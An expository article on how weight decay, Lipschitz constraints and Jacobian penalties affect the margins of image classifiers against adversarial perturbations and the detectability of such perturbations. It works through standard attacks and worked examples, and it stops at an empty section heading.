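# How regularization affects adversarial robustness and the detectability of adversarial perturbations

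## Decision boundaries, perturbations and detectors

Regularization is any addition to a machine-learning model's training that favours something beyond fitting the training labels, such as small weights or outputs that change slowly as the input changes. It is usually meant to keep a model from memorizing its training examples, but some forms are also used to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) added a small perturbation to a photograph that a neural network had labelled "whale", which changed the network's label to "turtle".

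Regularization may also make adversarial inputs easier to detect. The argument is that it pushes the classifier's decision boundary away from the data, so an attacker must change an input more to cross the boundary, and larger changes are easier to detect. Eydenberg, Khanna and Custer (2020) make roughly this argument in *Effects of Jacobian Matrix Regularization on the Detectability of Adversarial Samples*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and knew of no earlier study that had tested it. Each step could fail independently. A penalty might shrink a model's gradients without moving the boundary, and a heavily perturbed input might still resemble clean data in whatever the detector measures.

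### Classifiers, margins and penalties

A neural-network classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes from one class to another, and the margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary.

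Distance here depends on the choice of norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.03, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66.

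Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities depart from the true labels. Explicit regularization changes what training minimizes:

total = average loss + λ × penalty

The regularization strength λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at a very large λ the labels have little effect on training. The penalty can be the sum of the squared weights or, as in the Sandia experiments, the squared size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to all input values.

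### How far away the boundary is

For a linear classifier with two classes the margin has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a single score, w·x + b, and its label depends only on the sign, so the boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. Suppose a perturbation r carries x onto the boundary. Then w·(x + r) + b = 0, and therefore w·r = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖r‖, so the length of r is at least

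|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and r attains this minimum when it runs along w, that is, perpendicular to the boundary.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so x is at distance 20/5 = 4 from the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

Doubling w and b raises the score to 40 and the length of the score's gradient, which for a linear classifier is w itself, to 10. The distance is still 40/10 = 4, because doubling every coefficient in the equation of a line gives the same line. Likewise, halving w and b halves the gradient, but an attacker still needs the same perturbation. Smaller gradients alone therefore don't show that a regularizer has made a model more robust. A gradient penalty widens the margin only if it shrinks the gradient by a larger factor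 than the score. The ordinary loss keeps the score from shrinking by the same factor, because this loss is lower when the model is confidently right.

For perturbations measured in the L-infinity norm, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖ in the formula. In the example, an attacker who can change both coordinates then needs to shift each by only 20/7, or about 2.86. With more than two classes, the score becomes the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, and w becomes the difference between their weight vectors. The margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals.

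A deep network is not linear, but near a given input its gradient can stand in for w. Write z_c for the logit of the predicted class c and z_k for that of a rival k. The first-order estimate of the L2 margin is then

min over k of (z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_k‖

with every quantity taken at x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this estimate into an attack, also called DeepFool. It moves the input to where the linear approximation places the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2% to make sure of the crossing. The procedure is greedy, and its inventors say that it need not find the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) pins down one reason: the endpoint can lie on the boundary although the perturbation does not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must.

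The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot between the input and the boundary. The rate of that change is the curvature. For example, a score of tanh(5x) follows an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at x = 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. At x = 1 the boundary is 1 away, but the score is about 0.9999 and the slope about 0.0009, so the first-order formula gives a distance of about 1,100. Something similar, called gradient masking, can happen in a trained network, where the model's gradients become useless to an attack although the boundary is still close.

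*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses conditions under which the score and gradient at an input x limit how far away the decision boundary can be. Suppose the score at x is at most a in absolute value, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within distance 2a/C of x. The gradient's length then stays at or above 2C/3 within that distance. Following the gradient in the direction that moves the score towards zero, along a path of length 2a/C, would change the score by at least 4a/3. This is enough to flip its sign, so the boundary lies within 2a/C of x. Daniely and Mehalel prove that the conditions hold with high probability in random, untrained convolutional networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions. For typical inputs, a single gradient step with L2 length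 of order ‖x‖/√d then flips the sign of the score, where d is the number of input values. The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose gradients may vary more or less.

Evidence on whether trained networks are locally linear is mixed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of adversarial perturbations, describes most networks as approximately linear around a data point, apart from a few sharply curved directions. It also reports that in most networks the shortest L2 perturbation points nearly along the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined local linearity more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper found that an adversarial image lay many linear pieces away from the original, which it treats as a refutation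 of local linearity. Both findings can hold, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ. As the review points out, a piecewise linear network behaves like a smooth function on a coarser scale. Whether the first-order estimate is good enough for a particular model has to be measured on that model.

A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of L2 distance in the input, so the margin is at least the score divided by L, whatever the curvature. Overestimating L by a factor of ten makes this lower bound ten times smaller.

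### Attacks with a fixed budget and attacks that minimize distance

In practice, researchers measure robustness by attacking the model, using attacks that solve one of two optimization problems. Fixed-budget attacks search for a perturbation no larger than a preset size ε that causes an error, while minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes one.

The simplest fixed-budget attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

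x + ε × sign(∇loss)

If the loss were linear in the input, the fast gradient sign method would raise it as much as any perturbation with an L-infinity size of ε could. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation of that size. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn, so the effect grows with n for a fixed ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

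Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many small ones. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the method moves it back to the nearest point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is about typical networks, and it would most obviously fail under gradient masking.

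Among minimum-distance attacks, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation plus a constant times a term that is large until the classifier gives the wrong label. The attack also searches for the value of the constant. A higher confidence setting, κ, requires the wrong class to win by a wider gap in the logits, which usually takes a larger perturbation. The Boundary Attack needs no gradients. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves closer to the original, using only the labels that the model returns. This can take 10,000 to 100,000 queries per image.

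Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A fixed-budget attack uses a perturbation size set in advance, so models are compared by how often it succeeds, which is reported as adversarial accuracy. A minimum-distance attack can make the perturbation as large as necessary, so it nearly always succeeds and adversarial accuracy is close to zero for almost any model. The informative result is then the size of the perturbation it needed.

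Eydenberg and colleagues measured both patterns in one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. As they raised λ from 0 to 1, the mean L2 size of the gradient sign perturbations stayed at 1.66, while adversarial accuracy under that attack rose from 46% to 55%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, adversarial accuracy rose only from 2% to 5%, but the mean distance grew from 1.39 to 8.59. Someone who looked only at the Carlini–Wagner accuracies, or only at the size of the gradient sign perturbations, would wrongly conclude that the penalty had little or no effect on the boundary.

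Adversarial accuracy and mean distance are related but not interchangeable. Under a perfect attack with a fixed budget ε, adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε. Suppose one model classifies four test inputs correctly with margins of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another classifies them correctly with margins of 3 each. The mean distance is 3 for both, but at a budget of 2 the adversarial accuracy is 25% for the first and 100% for the second.

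Both measures also overestimate robustness when the attack is weak, because a weak attack can miss errors that exist within the budget or find a longer perturbation than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the gradient sign method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length. The gradient sign method needed 4.7% at the smallest budget that produced errors on 90% of images. The same network's apparent margin therefore differed by a factor of about 25 depending on the attack.

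### Detectors and AUROC

A detector is a separate test that checks whether an input has been perturbed. It computes a score for each input, often from the activity of the classifier's internal layers, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

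To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random perturbed input higher than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 and three perturbed ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the perturbed input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate perturbed inputs from clean ones perfectly.

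A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when perturbed inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is perturbed, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will raise more than fifty false alarms for every correct one.

An AUROC near 0 means that the detector separates clean and perturbed inputs almost perfectly but in the wrong order, scoring the clean inputs as more suspicious. A detector that could not distinguish them would have an AUROC of 0.5. Eydenberg and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.001 for one detector on high-confidence Carlini–Wagner perturbations against a network trained without the Jacobian penalty. Reversing the sign of the score would change this to 0.999, but the defender has to choose the sign beforehand, using perturbations already at hand (in this case, those of the gradient sign method). With that sign, the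 detector would miss nearly all of the Carlini–Wagner attacks at any threshold that avoided flagging the clean inputs.

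## Penalties on the weights

L2 weight decay, one of the most common explicit regularizers, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a linear classifier with weight vector w and bias b, this sum is ‖w‖², so the penalty makes w shorter. Since shrinking w and b by the same factor does not move the decision boundary, weight decay can make the classifier more robust only by changing the direction of w or the size of b relative to w.

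An L2 penalty does change the direction of w, because the ordinary loss depends on the length of w. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, an undated post on Thomas Tanay's website, explains how. Let y be an input's label, +1 or −1, and d(x) its signed distance from the boundary. The classifier's score is then ‖w‖ d(x). A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss, max(1 − y × score, 0), so an input stops contributing to the loss once it is on the correct side and at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. If w is long, this distance is tiny and almost all of the loss comes from misclassified inputs, so training turns the boundary to fit them. If w is short enough, every input contributes 1 − ‖w‖ y d(x), and the best direction maximizes the average of y d(x), which is an input's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the input is misclassified. Logistic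 regression behaves in much the same way when w is very long or very short.

For two classes of equal size with centres i and j, this mean distance is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the centres. The data fix ‖j − i‖, so only θ can change. At θ = 0 the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres, as in the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. Strong weight decay turns w towards this direction.

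### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that 98% of the training inputs lie at (1, 0) with label +1 or at (−1, 0) with label −1, in equal numbers. The other 2% are noisy, half of them at (−0.5, 0.1) with label +1 and half at (0.5, −0.1) with label −1. Judged by the first coordinate, the noisy inputs are on the wrong side, and only a slight difference in the second coordinate gives them away. By symmetry b = 0, and training with the hinge loss minimizes

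0.98 max(1 − w₁, 0) + 0.02 max(1 + 0.5w₁ − 0.1w₂, 0) + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

This has an exact solution for every λ:

| λ | w | θ | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.097, 0.0002) | 0° | 1.00 | 2% |
| 0.5 | (0.97, 0.002) | 0° | 1.00 | 2% |
| 0.001 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 | 2% |
| 0.0001 | (1, 10) | 84° | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | (1, 15) | 86° | 0.07 | 0% |

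As λ falls from 5 to 0.5, the weights grow tenfold but the boundary does not move. As λ falls further, w₁ stays at 1, the value at which the ordinary inputs reach zero loss, while w₂ grows to reduce the loss on the noisy inputs. At λ = 0.0001 the classifier gets every training input right, but an attacker needs only a tenth of the original perturbation to change the classification of an ordinary input.

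### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that strong adversarial perturbations arise in linear classifiers when the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. They reflect the centre of one class across the boundary. If the reflection lands on the other class's centre, an attacker has to make a typical member of one class resemble a typical member of the other. If it lands almost where it started, a tiny change is enough to cross the boundary. Their measure of adversarial strength compares these two distances, and it reduces to θ when the boundary passes close to the midpoint between the centres.

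Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. For normally distributed data whose variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along another, tilting the boundary's normal from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class centres differ only along the high-variance direction, cos θ falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so the mean distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six. So if the data have such low-variance directions, almost any accurate linear classifier has a counterpart that is nearly as accurate but has far smaller margins.

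Whether training produces the tilted classifier depends on the regularization. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST at seven regularization strengths. θ was about 4° at the strongest setting and about 83° at the weakest. By the cosine formula, the mean distance was roughly eight times smaller at the weakest setting. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength, so increasing weight decay up to that point improved both accuracy and robustness. Increasing it further still raised the distance but reduced accuracy.

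The penalty no longer helped when they transformed the pixels before training. After they normalized each pixel, the SVM's test error was only 1.2%, but θ was about 86°. After whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, θ was almost exactly 90° and perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ changed the label. Stretching a low-variance direction allows a small weight, which adds little to the penalty, to have the same effect that previously required a large one.

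### The exact equivalence for support vector machines

For SVMs there is an exact theorem linking the norm penalty to robustness. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider disturbances δ₁, …, δₘ to the m training inputs, whose lengths add up to at most c. They prove that minimizing the worst-case loss

max over δ of Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b), 0)

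is equivalent to minimizing

c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0)

The proof uses the fact that a disturbance δᵢ changes an input's score by at most ‖w‖ ‖δᵢ‖. The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does, so all the disturbances together can add at most c‖w‖ to the loss. They can reach this maximum if at least one input is misclassified, because the whole budget can go to that input, and its loss rises by as much as its score moves toward the wrong side. If no linear classifier separates the training data, every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one input.

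This is why the theorem requires non-separable data. The two-dimensional data set above is separable, so c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on its added loss. The same is true of SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which compare inputs in a feature space where the training data are always separable. The theorem also uses the unsquared norm, but Xu and colleagues note that penalizing the squared norm gives the same classifiers at a different regularization strength. If disturbances are measured in another norm, the penalty must use its dual norm, so protection against L-infinity disturbances requires an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights.

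Dividing both objectives by m turns the sum into an average loss and the coefficient c into λ = c/m, the average disturbance allowed per training input. An attacker who can move every input by at most λ stays within this budget, so the regularized loss is also an upper limit on the training loss under that attack. The theorem concerns only the loss on training data, and a low average loss is compatible with some inputs lying right next to the boundary, so it doesn't guarantee that test inputs have margins of λ.

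### How much regularization robustness needs

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models* that in high dimensions a randomly chosen boundary passes very close to any given point. If a hyperplane through the origin has n weights, each +1 or −1 at random, its distance from the point (1, …, 1) is |Σwᵢ|/√n, which averages about 0.8 however large n is. If all the weights are equal, the distance is √n, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. They suspect that a boundary with good margins is therefore hard to find during training.

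They tested this with logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, scaled to between 10 × 10 and 36 × 36 pixels, and on artificial data from two normal distributions. They computed the exact distance to the decision boundary instead of running an attack. On MNIST, the distance kept growing as they raised the L2 coefficient towards 1, but accuracy tended to fall, so a coefficient chosen for accuracy alone was a poor choice for robustness. Distance also took longer to converge than accuracy, so stopping training once accuracy levels off can end it while the distance is still growing. On the artificial data, which had no mislabelled or ambiguous images to fit, almost every coefficient gave nearly the best distance and accuracy.

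Dimension seems to have a weaker effect in their results than in their argument. When they divided distances by √n, to account for the classes also moving apart as dimension grows, the MNIST results were almost the same at every image size. Tanay and Griffin had likewise found that when they enlarged the digits to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool the SVM grew in proportion to the images and looked no smaller to a human.

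### Weight decay against adversarial training

Adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss, acts on the same quantities differently. If each input moves by an L2 distance ε in the worst direction, ‖w‖ y d(x) becomes ‖w‖ (y d(x) − ε). *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes this as shifting the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay changes the scale. If ε is larger than the distance between an input and a good boundary, the perturbation pushes the input into the other class and training can break down, while very strong weight decay only causes underfitting.

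The comparison of the two methods used logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, with the gradient sign attack at ε = 0.25. This attack is optimal against linear models, so the adversarial accuracies are not inflated by a weak attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from Goodfellow and colleagues | 98.4% | 1% |
| L2 penalty, weights initialized from the class means | 96% | 41% |
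| L2 penalty, random initialization | 96% | 36% |
| L1 penalty, random initialization | 96% | 57% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 | 96% | 71% |

The L1 penalty beats the L2 penalty here, as expected from the dual-norm rule for an L-infinity attack. Adversarial training beats both at the same clean accuracy. But Galloway and colleagues then tried an attack that sets a few pixels to white. It reduced the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy, while the L2 model initialized from the class means stayed reasonably accurate. This comparison may favor the L2 model, because they chose the pixels using the largest and smallest weights of the adversarially trained model and of a model with a strong L1 penalty.

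In the same paper, Galloway and colleagues adversarially trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without L2 weight decay (λ = 0.001). The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps. For L-infinity budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of adversarial accuracy, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy was only about 15% by then. The gain is modest and comes from a single pair of small networks without normalization layers, and it may not carry over to larger ones.

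They also compared the small network with a much larger adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues. The larger network was more accurate under L-infinity attacks up to a budget of about 40/255. But when 26% of pixel values were randomly swapped, which is closer to a noise test than an attack, the small network scored 63.1% and the large one 31.7%. The two were nearly equal under the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which searches for a few influential pixel values to change. With up to 1% of values changed, the attack succeeded 26.9% of the time against the small network and 28.4% against the large one.

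Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training reduces boundary tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why perturbations of adversarially trained networks look more like real image features. Galloway and colleagues argue that it instead forces a network to use low-variance directions to separate the classes, because it shifts them towards each other. As evidence, they cite the highly textured first-layer filters of their network without weight decay, but filter texture is only indirect evidence about the boundary.

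### Why the linear account weakens in deep networks

Part of the linear account also applies to deep networks. In a network with l layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), and no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by α multiplies every logit by αˡ. Halving all the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its logits by 16. As in the linear case, this does not move the decision boundary, but correctly classified inputs contribute more to the loss and so have more influence on training.

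The simple link between the size of the weights and the boundary no longer holds. If one ReLU layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the network computes the same function, but the sum of its squared weights can be very different. Part of any reduction in the penalty can therefore come from evening out the size of the weights across layers, which does not improve robustness.

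Normalization layers weaken the link further. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a unit's values over a batch of inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the weights that feed the unit by α multiplies both its values and their standard deviation by α, so the factor cancels. Decaying these weights therefore no longer rescales the logits, unless the penalty also covers the learned scale factors that usually follow the normalization. Weight decay still affects training indirectly, because a step of a given size changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one.

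Tanay and Griffin's results with preprocessed images suggest another problem. Every layer after the first takes features rather than pixels as input. Even a small weight on a feature that changes sharply with the pixels can produce a small margin in pixel space, as whitening did for the SVM.

Experiments are consistent with a real but limited effect. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* compares LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with weight decay of 0.0001 and of 0.1. With the stronger decay, test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and high-confidence adversarial perturbations for ten sample digits were larger and easier for humans to interpret. The post adds that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had been less successful with an L1 penalty on another kind of MNIST network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left training error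 above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, obtain a stronger result by limiting the network's local linear approximation instead of its weights. They limit the size of the Jacobian and offset that describe this approximation at each training input, and liken this to weight decay. They prove that if the network can also adjust its loss on each training input independently, the loss-minimizing classifier has a rank-one Jacobian aligned with the input. Its linear approximation has the largest possible distance to the boundary among those with a bounded offset relative to their gradients. The actual boundary may be closer if the network curves away from this approximation.

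### Lipschitz constants and certified margins

Weight decay also penalizes weights that do no harm to robustness. An attacker exploits how much a layer can stretch a small change in its input. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, has a spectral norm of 1, but its squared weights add up to 100. Weight decay would shrink this matrix, whereas limiting the spectral norm to 1 would not change it.

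If the first layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. ReLU activations never increase distances, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound K on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Dividing the score by K then gives a margin that no attack can breach. In a two-class network with score f(x), a perturbation r shorter than |f(x)|/K changes the score by at most K‖r‖, which is less than |f(x)|, so the label stays the same. With more than two classes, the relevant score is the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's. If K bounds the change in the whole vector of logits, the gap can change by at most √2 K per unit, because one logit can fall while the other rises. The certified L2 margin is therefore

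min over k of (z_c − z_k) / (√2 K)

where c is the predicted class and k runs over its rivals. Once K is known, computing this margin takes a single pass through the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the past decade of such networks, emphasize. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified margin of at least ε. Unlike adversarial accuracy, it cannot be inflated by a weak attack.

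A small K does not by itself imply a larger certified margin. As Galloway and colleagues note, dividing a network's output by a constant reduces K, but it shrinks the logit gaps by the same factor, so the certified margin stays the same.

For an ordinary network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product is 4. Ten such pairs have a product of about a million, which would make the certified margin about a million times too small. The product is too large because the direction one layer stretches most is not always the one the next layer stretches most. Even the exact constant can be pessimistic, because it is set by the steepest point in input space, which may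 be far from the data.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Tighter bounds exist, but Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, point out that accurate methods often solve one large optimization problem, a semidefinite program, for the whole network and scale poorly. They instead solve smaller random projections of the problem, layer by layer, and report competitive accuracy with better bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph dataset ImageNet.

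The alternative is to build the network so that the simple product is a tight bound. If every layer preserves the length of changes to its input, no stretching in one layer can cancel shrinking in another. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses such layers to certify the robustness of a network that labels each pixel of an image. The main difficulty has been keeping the weight matrices orthogonal during training without much extra computation. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, often underfitted even small data sets such as CIFAR-100, and did much worse on ImageNet.

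In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Their optimizer moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolutions, which normally combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image features. They did this because they proved that a single-channel convolution with circular padding and unit stride preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. They report the best clean and certified accuracy among comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and improvements of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1. Accuracy kept rising with model size, whereas it had levelled off in earlier designs.

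An L2 radius of 1 is still a small perturbation for a large image. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 0.0026, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Even on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, a certificate of radius 1 would not cover a shift of 0.03 in every value, because that shift has an L2 length of 1.66.

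Some recent work uses the Lipschitz limit as a training penalty, without providing a certificate. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) use a deep network to turn images into feature vectors, which a classifier compares with learned prototypes. If the classifier's margin in feature space is ε and the network stretches distances near the input by a factor of at most L, the margin in pixel space is at least ε/L. To limit L, they add Gaussian noise to the training inputs and penalize the network when the features change too much. On MNIST, the model kept about 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent with a perturbation size of 0.20, while the accuracy of the models without the Lipschitz penalty collapsed.

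Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical rather than certified. Caution is warranted because a random direction in n dimensions has a component of only about 1/√n along any particular direction, or about 1/28 for an MNIST image. If the features change steeply in just one direction, random noise will barely reveal it, but an attacker following the gradient will find that direction.

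## Penalties on the input gradient and the Jacobian

The derivatives of the loss with respect to the input give its slope in every direction, including steep directions that random noise is likely to miss. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute these derivatives. Penalizing them acts directly on the network's sensitivity to its input, whereas weight decay acts on it only through the weights.

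The older of the two common penalties is the squared length of the input gradient, ‖∇loss‖². Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation, because training has to backpropagate through a gradient that itself came from backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) later used the idea as a defence against adversarial perturbations. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, instead penalize the Jacobian J of the logits. Their penalty is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries:

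‖J‖_F² = Σ_c Σ_i (∂z_c/∂x_i)²

Row c of J is the gradient of the logit z_c, so a network with C classes has a Jacobian with C rows.

### Confidently classified inputs

The two penalties differ most on inputs that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. The usual classification loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. By the chain rule, its input gradient is

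∇loss = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ∇z_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the length of this gradient is q ‖∇z₁ − ∇z₂‖, where q is the probability of the wrong class. If q = 0.001, the squared length is a millionth of the squared slope of the logit gap. The gradient penalty then has almost no effect, however steep the logits are. The Jacobian penalty does not contain q, so it still applies.

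A network can lower the gradient penalty through gradient masking, by making its logits steeper without moving the decision boundary. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from the boundary and the logit gap grows by s per unit of distance. Then the probability of the wrong class is q = 1/(1 + eˢ), and the gradient has length s/(1 + eˢ), which falls from 0.24 at s = 2 to 0.00045 at s = 10. Misclassified inputs counteract this effect because their gradients grow with s, but a network that fits all its training data has no such inputs.

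Something like this seems to happen in ordinary networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a standard ResNet-50 image classifier on 10,000 ImageNet images. Projected gradient descent with ten steps failed on only 0.25% of them. The input gradients had an average L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 0.03 on the images where the attack failed, against about 3,000 where it succeeded. AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that includes one without gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the tiny gradients probably reflected high confidence rather than wide margins.

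Penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits has a similar weakness, because the softmax is nearly flat where one probability is close to 1. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared the two penalties on 2,000 MNIST training images and found that the logit penalty worked somewhat better, though it judged them by clean accuracy.

### A lower bound on the margin

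The Jacobian limits how quickly the logits can change, and this gives a lower bound on the margin. Suppose an attacker moves an input from x to x + r. The change in the logits equals the average of J along the straight line between the two points, multiplied by r. If S is the largest spectral norm of J on that line, the logits change by at most S‖r‖. S can therefore replace the global bound K in the certified margin of the previous section, and any perturbation that reaches the boundary satisfies

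‖r‖ ≥ min over k of (z_c − z_k) / (√2 S)

where c is again the predicted class and k a rival. S can be much smaller than K, since it depends only on the region that the attacker crosses.

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) states a bound of this form in which S is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within a ball around x whose radius is the margin itself. The paper's definition multiplies the gap by √2 instead of dividing by √2, which makes the bound too large by a factor of two. For example, a network with one input x and logits (x, −x) has a gap of 2 at x = 1, a Jacobian with norm √2, and a decision boundary at distance 1. Dividing gives 2/(√2 × √2) = 1, the correct distance, while multiplying gives 2.

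Sokolić and colleagues studied accuracy on new data rather than adversarial attacks. They show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface and every training input has a margin of at least γ, the difference between training and test error has an upper limit proportional to γ^(−k/2). Wider margins lower this limit, so they are useful even when nobody attacks the model.

The penalty controls S only loosely. Training evaluates J only at the training inputs, but S covers the whole path to the boundary, where the network may be much steeper. For example, the tanh(5x) score described earlier has a tiny Jacobian penalty at x = 1, where it is almost flat, but it is steep at the boundary. The Frobenius norm can also be up to √C times as large as the spectral norm. It is never smaller, so a low penalty guarantees a small spectral norm at that input.

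### Shrinking the logits without moving the boundary

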